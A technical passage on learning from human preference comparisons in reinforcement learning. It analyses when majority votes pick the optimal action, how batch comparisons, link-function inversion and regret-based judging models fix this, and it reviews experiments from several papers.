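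The difference matters for the judges in their experiments, two of which were logistic with γ = 1 and γ = 1,000. If the returns in the two-step example are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the switching point moves from 2.23 to 22.3, so the judge with γ = 1,000 would be far beyond it. With that judge, PEPS nearly always found the exact optimal policy in a small grid where the agent moved right or down. This fits the result for deterministic outcomes, assuming the moves involved no chance. PEPS also beat two earlier methods in processes with random transitions, but that doesn't show that the assumption held there.

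The experiments also included a linear judge with a slope of 0.01. The highest possible total reward in the grid was 2/3, so even the largest difference in reward gave the better trajectory only a 50.7% chance of winning. With this judge, PEPS did about as well as the earlier methods in the grid. The linear link guarantees that the majority is right, but when the margin is this small, a learner may not collect enough votes to identify the majority.

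### Recovering the returns

A learner that records which trajectories the judge saw can use the error rate on each pair to work out the difference between their returns. If the link function σ is known and strictly increasing, and one trajectory wins a fraction P of its comparisons with another, its return is higher by σ⁻¹(P), where σ⁻¹ is the inverse of σ. For the logistic link, this is ln(P/(1 − P))/γ.

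In the two-step example at γ = 10, the judge prefers the 0.9 trajectory to the sure 1 in 26.9% of comparisons. The formula converts this rate into a difference of −0.1. If the learner can also find out that the jackpot is better by 9, it can weight the two differences by how often each outcome occurs and get 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.81, the true value gap. The learner would then choose a1, although a2 wins almost two thirds of the comparisons.

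*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states the general result for a logistic judge who sees everything that happens. The judge's preference probabilities for all pairs of trajectories determine every return up to the same added constant, which doesn't change which policy is best. Xu and colleagues had cited this unknown constant as a reason ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms don't carry over to preferences. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, deal with it by measuring every return relative to one fixed reference trajectory.

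Their method, the Preference-to-Reward Interface (P2R), sits between the judge and an ordinary algorithm that learns from numerical rewards. It keeps a set of reward functions consistent with the judge's answers. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, P2R checks whether the functions roughly agree on the difference between that reward and the reference's. If they do, P2R returns the difference without asking the judge. Otherwise it has the judge compare the trajectory with the reference many times, applies the inverse of the link function to the average answer, and removes the reward functions that fit the result badly. Wang and colleagues prove that any learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards can find a nearly optimal policy this way, with no more interaction than it would need with real rewards. The proof doesn't assume that the optimal action is a Condorcet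 winner.

They do need the slope of the link to be at least some α > 0 over the whole range of differences, and the number of questions to the judge grows with 1/α². For a logistic judge with γ = 1 and D = 10, α is about 0.000045, so 1/α² is almost 500 million. Wang and colleagues point out that α can shrink exponentially with the length of the process, and they conjecture that a more local measure of slope could replace it.

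The worst-case figure is too pessimistic for the two-step example, because the learner only has to find out that a1 is better, not by how much. At γ = 1, a few hundred comparisons are enough. At γ = 10, the learner must show that the jackpot is better than the sure payment by more than 0.9, the break-even point. A judge this sharp would make only about one mistake in 8,100 comparisons if the difference were 0.9, so it takes about 24,000 comparisons without a mistake to rule out a difference of 0.9 or less with 95% confidence. A sharper judge therefore makes the returns harder to infer, and also turns the majority against a1.

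These figures assume that the judge answers independently each time the same pair appears, but a person who remembers the pair will probably repeat the first answer. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about extending their method to longer rankings, which would require one evaluator to rank several copies of the same two items independently.

### What the learner has to know

A learner doesn't need to know how sharp a logistic judge is. If it assumes the wrong γ, it scales all the inferred reward differences by the same factor, and the best action stays the same. But the shape of the link does matter. Wang and colleagues show this with three final states, where the first beats the second with probability 0.7, the second beats the third with probability 0.8, and the first beats the third with probability 0.903. A logistic link with γ = 1 explains these probabilities if the states have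 rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A piecewise linear link whose slope roughly halves for differences above 0.3 also explains them, with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

Suppose that one action leads to the first state with probability 0.61 and to the third otherwise, and that another always leads to the second. (The paper swaps 0.61 and 0.39, but the example doesn't work that way.) The first action's expected return is −0.024 under the logistic link and 0.005 under the other link, while the second action's is 0 under both. Without knowing the link function, we can't tell which action is better, even if we know all the probabilities exactly. Zhang and Ying designed Sign-SZPO for an unknown link function.

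A small departure from the assumed shape can also lead the learner to choose the wrong action. Suppose that the judge in the two-step example is logistic with γ = 10 but gives the opposite answer by accident one time in a hundred. The jackpot then wins 99% of its comparisons with the sure payment, and a learner that doesn't allow for accidents infers a difference of ln(99)/10 = 0.46 instead of 9. This is below the break-even point, so the learner chooses a2, and more data will only make it more confident. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* cautions that results of this kind depend heavily on the exact structure of the noise and on having unlimited data.

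With a noiseless judge there are no errors to learn from, which is why no learner could tell the jackpots of 1.5 and 10 apart in the previous section. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give another example. A safe action always pays 0, and a risky one has an even chance of a win or a loss of 10. Here are two reward functions for it:

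| | Win | Safe | Loss | Expected return of the risky action | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 11 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 | Risky |
| **Second** | 9 | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | Safe |

A noiseless judge gives the same answers in both cases. A logistic judge with γ = 0.1 would prefer the win to the safe outcome 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. Knox and colleagues connect this to utility theory, in which only choices between lotteries reveal how much better one outcome is than another.

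P2R with a logistic judge is a counterexample to the claim by Zhang and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, that every comparison-based algorithm requires the optimal policy to be the Condorcet winner. Their algorithm relies on a noiseless judge and records only the number of wins for each pair of actions. Those counts would not be enough even with a logistic judge. At γ = 10, a1 would get the same 34.2% of votes against a2 if its reward were always 0.935, but a2 would then be the better action. A learner that also records which trajectories produced each vote can distinguish the two cases, given the shape of the link function and enough votes.

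Zhang and colleagues compared their algorithm with P2R and other methods on a version of the two-step process. Their algorithm did better than P2R and ran about 34 times faster, which they attributed to the difficulty of training reward models. But if P2R got its answers from the same noiseless judge, it had no error rates to work with, and the comparison is weak evidence of how it would do with a logistic judge.

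## Comparing batches of trajectories instead of single ones

When the majority prefers the wrong action, collecting more votes on single trajectories only makes the wrong result more certain, so Zhang and colleagues have the judge compare batches instead. The learner runs each action M times, and the judge picks the batch with the higher average return. In the two-step example, a1 has a one-in-ten chance of a jackpot that exceeds a2's guaranteed return by 9, and otherwise falls short of it by 0.1. One jackpot therefore outweighs as many as 89 ordinary runs. For M up to 90, a1 wins if its batch contains at least one jackpot, which has probability 1 − 0.9^M. This probability is 10% for a single trajectory, 52% for a batch of 7 and 92% for a batch of 24.

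Comparing batches helps because the votes then depend on the size of the returns, not only on their order. Lowering the jackpot from 10 to 1.5 makes a2 the better action but doesn't change noiseless votes on single trajectories. With batches of 24, the same change cuts a1's share of the votes from 92% to less than 9%, because a1 now needs at least five jackpots to come out ahead. A batch approximates the lottery that an action offers, and Knox and colleagues noted that choices between lotteries reveal how much better one outcome is than another.

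### How large a batch must be

According to Zhang and colleagues' Lemma 1, the optimal action is the Condorcet winner in every state once M is at least a constant times D²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest value gap in the process. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality: if M independent quantities all lie in an interval of width w, the probability that their average falls at least t below its expected value is at most exp(−2Mt²/w²).

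Pair each trajectory of the optimal action with one of the rival's, and take the difference in return for each pair. Each difference lies between −D and D, so w is 2D, and its mean is Δ. The optimal action fails to win only if the average difference is zero or less, which means that it has fallen at least Δ below its mean. Setting t = Δ gives

P(optimal action fails to win) ≤ exp(−MΔ² / (2D²))

With M = 8D²/Δ², the right-hand side is exp(−4), or about 0.018, so the optimal action wins at least 98% of votes, far more than a majority. Setting the right-hand side to one half gives a threshold of about 1.4D²/Δ². Applying the inequality to the 2M separate returns, each in an interval of width D, halves this threshold to about 0.7D²/Δ².

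The Cantelli condition also applies to batches. Averaging M pairs leaves the mean difference at Δ but divides its standard deviation s by √M, so the optimal action wins if M is larger than s²/Δ². The learner has to know both s and Δ to use this threshold.

A smaller batch than the lemma requires is enough, even when the learner knows only D and Δ. The optimal action can lose the vote when the difference in return is skewed, and averaging quickly reduces skew. The Berry–Esseen theorem, a standard result in probability, limits how far the distribution of an average can be from a bell curve, whose median equals its mean. If Δ is larger than s/√M, the Cantelli condition already guarantees that the optimal action wins. If not, a bell curve would put its vote share above one half by at least 0.34√M Δ/s, and the theorem limits the error in that figure to 0.48(D + Δ)/(s√M). The margin exceeds the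 error whenever M is at least 3D/Δ, so a batch of that size is always enough. This argument is not in the paper, but it makes the repair look more practical. When the value gap is 1% of the reward bound, the lemma's constant requires 80,000 trajectories per action, while 3D/Δ is 300.

The table compares the thresholds in the two-step example with ε = 0.1, for two sizes of jackpot.

| Source of the threshold | Batch size, D = 10 | Batch size, D = 1,000 |
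|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 7 | 693 |
| Cantelli condition, s²/Δ² | 12 | 1,234 |
| 3D/Δ | 38 | 3,337 |
| Hoeffding's inequality on 2M separate returns | 106 | about 860,000 |
| The lemma's own inequality, solved at one half | 212 | about 1.7 million |
| The lemma's constant, 8D²/Δ² | 1,220 | about 9.9 million |

Hoeffding's inequality gives such a loose bound here because it allows for returns that constantly vary across the whole range, whereas a1's return is nearly always 0.9. Still, no general threshold can grow more slowly than D/Δ. If one action returns D with a small probability q and 0 otherwise, and the other always returns a tiny positive amount, the first needs a batch of about 0.69/q trajectories, or 0.69D/Δ, to win a majority of comparisons.

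Below the threshold, a slightly larger batch can make the majority prefer the worse action. Suppose the courier's motorway scores 17 when it is clear, six times in ten, and 6 when it is jammed, while the back road always scores 12. The motorway is better on average, at 12.6, and it wins 60% of votes on single deliveries. In a batch of two, a jam loses 6 points relative to the back road and a clear run gains only 5, so the motorway wins only when both runs are clear. That gives it 36% of votes, and the majority switches to the back road. The motorway wins 65% of votes with batches of three, 48% with batches of four and 68% with batches of five.

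The learner cannot determine from the votes alone whether its batches are large enough. For any M, a process with a rarer and larger jackpot could produce almost the same votes but have a different optimal action. The learner therefore needs to know in advance how small the value gap might be relative to the reward bound.

The lemma assumes a noiseless judge. A judge with a logistic link can need a smaller batch, because its noise already has some of the effect of averaging. At a sharpness of γ = 10, a1 gets 34% of votes on single trajectories but 52% with batches of four, whereas a noiseless judge needs batches of seven. As M grows, the average difference approaches Δ and the vote share approaches σ(Δ), which is always above one half but may be only just above it. At γ = 1 the share rises from 53% towards 69%, but at γ = 0.1 it rises only from 51.9% to 52.0%, so batching for a very noisy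 judge uses more trajectories with almost no gain.

### Batched Sequential Action Dueling

Zhang and colleagues add the batched vote to the backward method from the first section and call the result Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD). While settling step l, BSAD repeats the following procedure.

1. In steps 1 to l − 1, the learner explores. Every action has a score that starts at 1, and the learner takes the action with the highest score. The scores include a bonus that shrinks as the learner visits a state at step l more often, so they steer it towards states that it has rarely reached.
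2. On arriving in a state at step l, the learner picks a champion as RUCB does and uses it on M visits to that state. It then picks a challenger, again as RUCB does, and uses that on the next M visits. After step l it follows the policy that it has already chosen for later steps.
3. After 2M visits, the judge compares the two batches, and the learner adds one win to its tally.
4. When every state at step l has an action whose share of wins against each rival, minus a margin for error, is at least one half, the learner fixes those actions and moves to step l − 1.

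The learner therefore gets one bit of information from 2M runs that pass through the same state. It doesn't need a model of the transitions and never estimates a reward.

The stopping rule is reliable only if the batches are large enough. Because the margins are wide, every observed share of wins very likely lies within its margin of the true preference probability. When this holds, the learner can accept only the Condorcet winner, the action that beats every rival. If the optimal action is the Condorcet winner, the learner therefore cannot accept a worse one. If M is too small and a worse action is the Condorcet winner, the learner will almost certainly accept the worse action.

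Theorem 1 gives the number of runs that the learner needs to find the exact optimal policy, provided that M is large enough. In a slightly simplified form, and without constants and most logarithms, it is

S A³ H³ M log(1/δ) / (G × R)²

Here S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps, and δ sets the allowed probability of failure. G is the smallest probability gap in the process, where a gap is the optimal action's vote share minus one half. R is the probability of reaching the hardest-to-reach state under the policy that reaches it most often. The bound is 10,000 times larger when R is 0.01 than when R is 1.

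If M is of order D²/Δ², G is close to one half and the bound depends on the value gap in the same way as bounds for learning from numerical rewards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is almost no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from extra factors of A and H. That is a fair reading of the formula, but the formula measures only the number of runs of the process and leaves out the work of a judge who has to average M returns correctly for each action.

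### Choosing between larger batches and more votes

The bound has M in the numerator and the squared probability gap in the denominator. A larger batch uses more trajectories per vote but usually makes the vote more decisive, so fewer votes are needed. For the two-step example with D = 10, the next table gives 1/G², which is proportional to the number of votes, and M/G², which is proportional to the number of trajectories.

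| Batch size M | a1's share of votes | Votes, 1/G² | Trajectories, M/G² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | never finds a1 | never finds a1 |
| 7 | 52.2% | 2,120 | 14,900 |
| 8 | 57.0% | 207 | 1,650 |
| 12 | 71.8% | 21 | 253 |
| 24 | 92.0% | 5.7 | 136 |
| 48 | 99.4% | 4.1 | 197 |
| 212 | almost 100% | 4.0 | 848 |
| 1,220 | almost 100% | 4.0 | 4,880 |

The smallest batch size that works, 7, is a poor choice. Increasing it to 8 cuts the total number of trajectories needed by a factor of nine, and the best size is near 24. Beyond that, the outcome of the vote is already almost certain, so extra trajectories add almost no information. The batch size from the lemma's constant would require about 36 times as many trajectories in total as a batch size of 24. If the judge's time depends on the number of questions rather than the amount to watch, larger batches look better, but going beyond 48 helps little.

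Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiment, which used a version of the two-step process with two copies of the starting state, reached with different probabilities. BSAD failed with batches of two and four, which fits the calculation that a1 wins only 19% and 34% of votes at those sizes. With larger batches it found the optimal policy, and the number of runs it needed first fell and then rose as M increased.

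They also compared BSAD with four other methods. One was a batched version of PEPS, the method by Xu and colleagues that also avoids estimating rewards. PEPS explores for a fixed number of runs, whereas BSAD stops as soon as its votes are decisive. BSAD did better than PEPS at every exploration length they tried. It also did better than P2R and REGIME, which both infer rewards from preferences, and nearly matched Q-learning, which was given the real rewards. On a single processor, the average running times were 171 milliseconds for BSAD, 179 for PEPS, 1,090 for Q-learning, 4,614 for REGIME and 5,898 for P2R.

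The experiment confirms that the repair works in the process that motivated it. It is weaker evidence about how the methods would rank in other processes, because this one has only two steps and the simulated judge averages every batch perfectly. The running times include only computation, and a person would take far longer to compare two batches of 24 trajectories than any of these programs takes to run.

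### Comparing whole policies with an unknown link function

BSAD keeps separate tallies for every state, so it suits small processes but not a robot controlled by a neural network, which has too many possible states. Zhang and Ying's Sign-SZPO uses batches differently, to compare two versions of a whole policy. It assumes only that the link function is increasing, smooth and symmetric between the two sides.

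A list of d numbers, called parameters, determines the policy. In each round, the learner adds a small random change v to the parameters to make a second version of the policy. It then collects N pairs of batches, each pair containing one batch of M trajectories from each version. The judge votes once on each pair. If the changed version wins a majority of the N votes, the learner moves the parameters a short distance in the direction of v. Otherwise it moves them in the opposite direction.

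For a small change, the difference in expected return between the two versions is roughly proportional to how well v lines up with the direction of steepest improvement. A correct majority therefore shows whether moving along v increases expected return. The learner doesn't need the size of the improvement, so unlike P2R, it never has to invert the link function.

The majority has to be correct, though, and the previous sections show how it can fail to be. Zhang and Ying measure this risk with a quantity they call distinguishability, written here as ε(M). It is the smallest difference in expected return above which the better of any two policies is sure to win by a required margin. That margin is half of what the judge would give to a difference that was half as large but certain. The paper defines ε(M) as the largest such difference in expected return, but the proof works only with the smallest.

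Their example compares a sure reward of 1 with a policy whose expected reward is higher by ε but which usually gambles on 5 or nothing. A noiseless judge of single trajectories favors the better policy only when ε is above 0.375. This threshold falls to 0.277 with a logistic judge at γ = 1 and to zero with a linear judge. Larger batches also help. At ε = 0.25, comparing batches of three instead of single trajectories raises the better policy's share of a noiseless judge's votes from 40% to 51%.

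For returns between 0 and H, Zhang and Ying use Hoeffding's inequality again to show that ε(M) is at most of order H/√M, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Halving the limit takes about four times as many trajectories per batch. The constants in their proof are large. Even for a noiseless judge, the bound is about 6.7H/√M, so it is uninformative until M reaches 45. Guaranteeing a correct vote between policies that differ by a tenth of H would take batches of about 4,400 trajectories. As with Lemma 1, this bound is a worst case over all processes, so we can infer little from it about a particular one.

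Their main theorem limits how steep the expected return can still be at the policy that the learner ends up with. After T rounds, the average steepness is at most of order

√d × [ √(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) × N^(1/4)) + √ε(M) ]

where σ′(0) is the slope of the link function at zero. More rounds reduce the first term and more votes per round reduce the second. Only larger batches, or a judge with a more nearly linear link, reduce the third. Since ε(M) shrinks with √M, halving the third term takes about sixteen times as many trajectories per batch. The theorem also leaves open where the learner ends up, since a policy at which the expected return is level need not be the best one.

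The size of the random change matters for the same reason. In ordinary optimization of this kind, a smaller change gives a better estimate of the slope, but here it can make the two policies differ by less than ε(M), and the majority may then favor the worse one. Zhang and Ying therefore recommend a moderate change, large enough for the judge to tell the policies apart.

They also suggest asking several judges about each pair and using the majority answer, which acts like a sharper judge and reduces the second term. This can backfire. In the two-step example, a linear judge gives a1 54% of single votes, so a learner that pools all the votes will eventually choose correctly. Suppose instead that 1,001 such judges vote on every pair and the learner keeps only the majority answer for each. The panel almost always recognises the jackpot, but it also prefers 1 to 0.9 about 62% of the time, and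 a1 wins only 44% of the majority answers. The learner should count the individual votes across all pairs.

### Tests in a world with random transitions

Zhang and Ying's main experiments used simulated robots, whose movements involve little chance. They also tested Sign-SZPO in a small world of 25 squares where chance plays a large part. Each square has a 50% chance of carrying a reward, which is drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero. The agent starts in the middle and takes ten steps. Half the time, the environment replaces the agent's chosen move with a random one, using probabilities specific to the square the agent is on.

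A hundred simulated judges voted on pairs of trajectories, and every method collected 1,000 trajectories between updates. When the votes followed a logistic link function, Sign-SZPO did about as well as the best of the methods given the correct link. When the votes followed a linear link and the other methods incorrectly used a logistic one, Sign-SZPO improved fastest. ZPG, an earlier method by Zhang and Ying that inverts the assumed link, reached a similar return more slowly. Methods that train a reward model or use the logistic formula directly ended up with worse policies.

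In the robot tests, the same mistake about the link lowered ZPG's return by more than 200 points on each of two robots and Sign-SZPO's by about 50. Before the change, ZPG had been slightly ahead on both.

These results support the claim that a learner can do without the link function. They don't test whether comparing batches helps, because every experiment used a batch size of one. The small world was also a fairly easy case for single trajectories, because linear judges always favor the better policy on average and rewards drawn from a bell curve rarely produce anything like a jackpot. In the version published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026, Zhang and Ying describe the experiments as a proof of concept, not as definitive evidence about human judges.

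### Can people judge averages?

The main objection to batches is that people may not be able to average many trajectories. Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing batches should not be much harder than comparing single trajectories if the batches are not "unbearably large". In their examples, an evaluator reads several responses from each version of a language model, or watches several flights by each version of a drone controller, and decides which version is better overall. Zhang and Ying, however, concede that most judges, including people, may not aggregate a large batch accurately, so they prefer a smaller M where possible.

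Comparing batches gives people more material to review and also requires them to judge how much better or worse each run is. To judge a batch correctly in the two-step example, they have to decide whether one much better run makes up for 23 slightly worse ones. Comparing single trajectories only requires them to decide which one is better.

A judge who takes a shortcut can lose all the benefit of comparing batches. One shortcut is to match the trajectories in pairs and choose the action that wins more pairs. With batches of 11, a judge who averages prefers a1 69% of the time, while a judge who counts wins prefers it 0.03% of the time, because counting wins is a majority vote over single-trajectory comparisons. Another shortcut is to compare only the best trajectory in each batch. With batches of 24, a judge who does this chooses a1 92% of the time, which is right if the jackpot is 10 but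 wrong if it is 1.5.

In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare groups of trajectories. They trained a simulated robot to look for objects in a house while balancing five aims, including speed, exploration and safety. The robot takes the relative weights on these aims as an input, so a user can change its behavior without retraining it. To find the weights that suited a situation, such as being late for a meeting, they showed a user two groups of runs, each from its own setting of the weights, and the user chose the group that fitted the situation better.

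They scored each method by how similar the inferred weights were to weights chosen by experts, where 1 means the proportions match perfectly. They also measured how often people picked the run produced for a given situation over a run produced for a different situation. Each of the three conditions below involves 50 trajectories on each side.

| Runs per group | Answers from the user | Similarity to experts' weights | Run matched its situation |
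|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| 2 | 25 | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.862 | 58.8% |

For the same amount of viewing, comparing groups of two or five runs worked better than comparing single runs, and groups of two worked best. Groups of five also produced fewer answers, so their lower result doesn't show that they were too hard to judge. When Hwang and colleagues used ten answers in both conditions, the similarity was 0.793 for groups of two and 0.862 for groups of five. Comparisons of single runs took 500 answers to reach 0.897. People can evidently give useful answers about small groups, and each of those answers can be more informative than one about a single pair of runs.

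However, the study doesn't show that people average returns. The groups differed in what the robot was trying to do, so a user could look for a consistent difference in style instead of weighing rare successes against common failures. In their mathematical analysis, Hwang and colleagues even define a group as preferred if it wins more than a set share of the matched pairs. They calculate that groups of five are enough for 95% reliability when that share is two thirds, but they assume that each pair is more likely than not to favor the right group, which is false in the two-step example.

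A more direct test would show people batches in which one action usually does slightly worse but occasionally does much better. By changing only the size of the rare success, for example from 1.5 to 10, researchers could see whether people vote based on the average, the number of wins or the most striking run.

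## Judging only part of what an action leads to

Larger batches help when chance makes single trajectories misleading, but not when every trajectory in the batch leaves out consequences that matter or continues in the wrong way. With either flaw, the optimal action can lose every vote even if nothing in the process is random and the judge makes no mistakes.

Suppose that action A gives a reward of 0 now and 10 at the next step, while action B gives 1 now and nothing later. A's return is 10 and B's is 1, but if the judge sees only the first step of each trajectory and compares the rewards, B wins every time. Learners use short clips because long ones are hard to compare. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out in *SP3O* that people would struggle to compare recordings of self-driving cars that last for hours.

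### Two models of what people judge

Knox and colleagues call the total reward within a clip its partial return. If C₁ and C₂ are the partial returns of two clips of equal length, the partial-return model is

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(C₁ − C₂)

where σ is the logistic link. They describe this as the standard assumption in research on learning rewards from comparisons, and propose replacing it with one based on regret. The regret R of a clip is the sum of the value gaps of the actions in it:

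R = Δ(s₁, a₁) + Δ(s₂, a₂) + … + Δ(s_L, a_L)

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(R₂ − R₁)

An optimal action adds nothing to a clip's regret, and any other action adds what it costs compared with the best choice. For one-step clips of A and B, the two models give opposite results:

| | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of A | 0 | 0 |
| Clip of B | 1 | 9 |
| A's share of votes, γ = 1 | 26.9% | 99.99% |
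| A's share of votes, noiseless judge | 0% | 100% |

If people judge one-step clips by regret, the optimal action is always the Condorcet winner, because its share of votes against any rival is σ(Δ). This holds even when outcomes are random, because the judge credits an action for its expected value, regardless of how it turns out. In the earlier jackpot example, where the value gap Δ is 0.81, a1 would win 69% of votes at γ = 1, the same share it approaches as batches grow.

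In a process without randomness, regret also equals the best achievable return from the clip's first state minus the sum of the clip's reward and the best achievable return from its last state. In a random process, this formula makes the judgment depend on luck again, and a noiseless judge who used it would again vote for a1 only 10% of the time.

The drawback is that the learner relies on the judge to have already solved the problem, since someone who can work out the value gaps of two actions knows which is better. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people will be worse at recognizing optimal behavior in areas where they have less expertise.

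### What people did in a delivery game

People can consider what would happen after a clip ends without having complete knowledge. Knox and colleagues give the example of a clip that shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash. In another clip, a car scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

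To test the two models, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare three-step clips of a delivery van on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move usually cost 1 or 2. The participants first learned these values and drove the van themselves. The researchers later removed anyone who did badly on a test of the rules or ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 1,812 answers from 50 of the 143 participants.

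They fitted each model to part of the data and measured its prediction loss on the rest. The last column below converts this loss into roughly the typical probability the model gave to a person's answer.

| Model | Prediction loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Freely fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted the answers better, but neither model predicted them very well. The difference may be smaller for ordinary clips, because Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagreed.

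The last row comes from a model with free weights on the clip's reward, the value of its first state and the value of its last state. Relative to a weight of 1 for the reward, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the last state and −0.53 for the first. Under regret, they would be 1 and −1, and under partial return, both would be zero. In a vote between two actions in the same state, the value of the first state cancels out, so only the weight on the last state matters. With a weight of 0.94, a judge would score A at 9.4 and B at 1, and choose correctly. Any weight above 0.1 would be enough. But if B's reward were 9.5, the same judge would prefer B to A, which is worth 10.

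This is good evidence that people consider what the actions in a clip will lead to when they know the map and the rules, but much weaker evidence about judges who see a few seconds of an unfamiliar task.

Knox and colleagues also used the answers to learn reward functions, and scored the resulting policies on a scale where random behavior gets 0 and optimal behavior gets 1. With the first 1,437 answers, the regret model led to a score of 0.999 and the partial-return model to −12.7. The partial-return score was so low because adding the same amount to the reward of every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, but it can change the best policy. An agent that gains from every step will avoid finishing. When the data also included clips that ended early, both models led to nearly optimal policies given enough answers. With fewer than about 90 answers per learner,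 the regret model still did so more often.

### When the learner assumes the wrong model

A judge who counts only the reward in a clip misleads some learners but not others. Suppose the judge also compares clips of the second step. The second step after A, with a reward of 10, beats the first step of B, with a reward of 1, and the other two steps tie at 0. A learner that infers rewards from these comparisons and then plans ahead will choose A, but one that takes the winner of the vote between the first steps will choose B.

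*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. The learner then finds each action's optimal advantage, which is the negative of its value gap, but treats it as the action's reward. The optimal advantages of A and B are 0 and −9.

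If the learner finds the advantages exactly, mistaking them for rewards does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so the highest total an agent can collect from any state is also 0, and it gets this only by always acting optimally. The agent doesn't need to plan, because the action with the highest advantage in each state is the best one. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm improved faster with advantages as rewards than with the true rewards.

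With limited data, the learner's estimates can all be off by an unknown constant, the same problem that caused the score of −12.7. Suppose each move costs 1 and the agent takes a step towards its goal and then a step back. The first step has an advantage of 0 and the second −2. If the learner's estimates are all too high by 1.5, the round trip appears to gain 1, so the agent will go back and forth forever. If the estimates are too low, the agent will tend to finish even in tasks where it should keep going. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues could usually predict which method would do better by checking whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total.

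A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended and to fix the reward there at zero. In tests, this moved the best estimate in each state closer to 0 but didn't remove the bias. Choosing the action with the highest estimate, without adding the estimates up over time, avoids the problem because shifting every action's estimate by the same constant doesn't change which is highest.

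That shortcut is dangerous if people really judge by partial return, because B would then have the highest number in the first state. In Knox and colleagues' earlier simulations, wrongly assuming regret also did more damage than wrongly assuming partial return.

The same issue arises with chatbots. According to the 2024 paper, the developers of systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 had people compare single replies, then trained the model to give highly rated replies as if nothing came after them. When a chatbot can either guess immediately or ask a question that will lead to a much better answer later, this training favors the guess if raters count only the help in the reply itself, but correctly favors the question if they judge by regret. Knox and colleagues prefer the regret interpretation because it would explain why the training works so well, but this is indirect evidence of how raters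 judge replies.

Partial return also has practical advantages. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that it makes learning a reward function simpler and that much research builds on it.

### A judge who expects the current policy to continue

Assmus and colleagues propose a model between the two. Their judge adds the reward in the clip to an estimate of what the policy on display will achieve afterwards. This requires less knowledge than regret, since the judge has to predict only the behavior they are watching, not the best possible behavior. For a clip of L steps, the judge's score is

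reward in the first L − 1 steps + d^(L−1) × (Q(s_L, a_L) + error)

Here Q is the expected return under the current policy, and d is a discount factor below 1 that gives less weight to later rewards, including those within the clip. The error can be up to ν in either direction. With a one-step clip, the judge compares the Q-values of the two actions directly and prefers A to B unless the error is large.

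The model implies a trade-off in the length of clips. If the judge can watch N steps in total, Assmus and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

(1/(1 − d)) × √(L ln(2/δ)/N) + d^(L−1) × ν

Longer clips increase the first term, because the judge sees fewer of them, and reduce the second, because less depends on the judge's guess about the future. The second term shrinks slowly when d is close to 1. At d = 0.99, a 50-step clip still leaves 61% of the judge's possible error.

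Their method, SP3O, uses such comparisons to improve a policy without training a reward model. They tested it on three simulated robots against three methods that compare whole trajectories, including Zhang and Ying's ZPG. For each robot, SP3O outperformed all three methods on the longest tasks with at least one of the three clip lengths tested. On one robot, the best clip length grew as the judge watched more steps, as the formula predicts.

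These results don't show that people judge clips this way. The simulated judge estimated the future from the rewards the robot went on to collect, so it in effect had information about steps outside the clip. In a second experiment, Assmus and colleagues trained a language model to write less toxic text. SP3O, which compared sentences, did better than one method that compared whole passages and about as well as another. As passages got longer, SP3O reduced toxicity faster and the other two slowed down. But the judge was a program that scored each sentence by itself, with no estimate of what would follow, so the experiment supports comparing short pieces of text more than it supports the model of looking ahead.

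### The wrong continuation

Looking ahead can also produce the wrong winner if the current policy is bad. Suppose that action a1 leads to a state, x, where the best follow-up pays 10 but the current policy chooses one that pays 0. Action a2 pays 5 immediately and nothing later. The optimal action is a1, but the result of a vote on one-step clips depends on what the judge counts:

| What the judge counts | A against B | a1 against a2 |
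|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | B wins, 1 to 0 | a2 wins, 5 to 0 |
| Also the current policy's future reward | A wins, 10 to 1 | a2 wins, 5 to 0 |
| Also the best possible future reward | A wins, 10 to 1 | a1 wins, 10 to 5 |

Showing the judge complete rollouts doesn't help, because those that start with a1 all return 0. Even a judge who uses regret would then prefer a2, because the a1 rollout has a regret of 10, all from the bad choice in x, while the a2 rollout has a regret of 5. A longer clip helps a judge who counts only visible reward choose between A and B, but it can mislead a judge who uses regret by including the policy's later mistakes.

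The vote for a2 is correct advice for an agent that will later choose badly in x, but the optimal policy would choose well in x and so would not take a2.

A learner that improves its whole policy gradually, as SP3O does, may avoid the problem. If its policy picks the good follow-up in x with probability q, a1 is worth 10q on average and overtakes a2 once q is above one half. But while a2 is ahead, training favors choosing a1 less often, which gives the learner fewer chances to learn what works in x.

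### Why the last step comes first

PPS and BSAD avoid the problem because they work backwards from the last step. They first compare the two follow-ups in x, after which there are no more choices to get wrong, and the one that returns 10 wins. Rollouts from a1 then return 10, so a1 wins.

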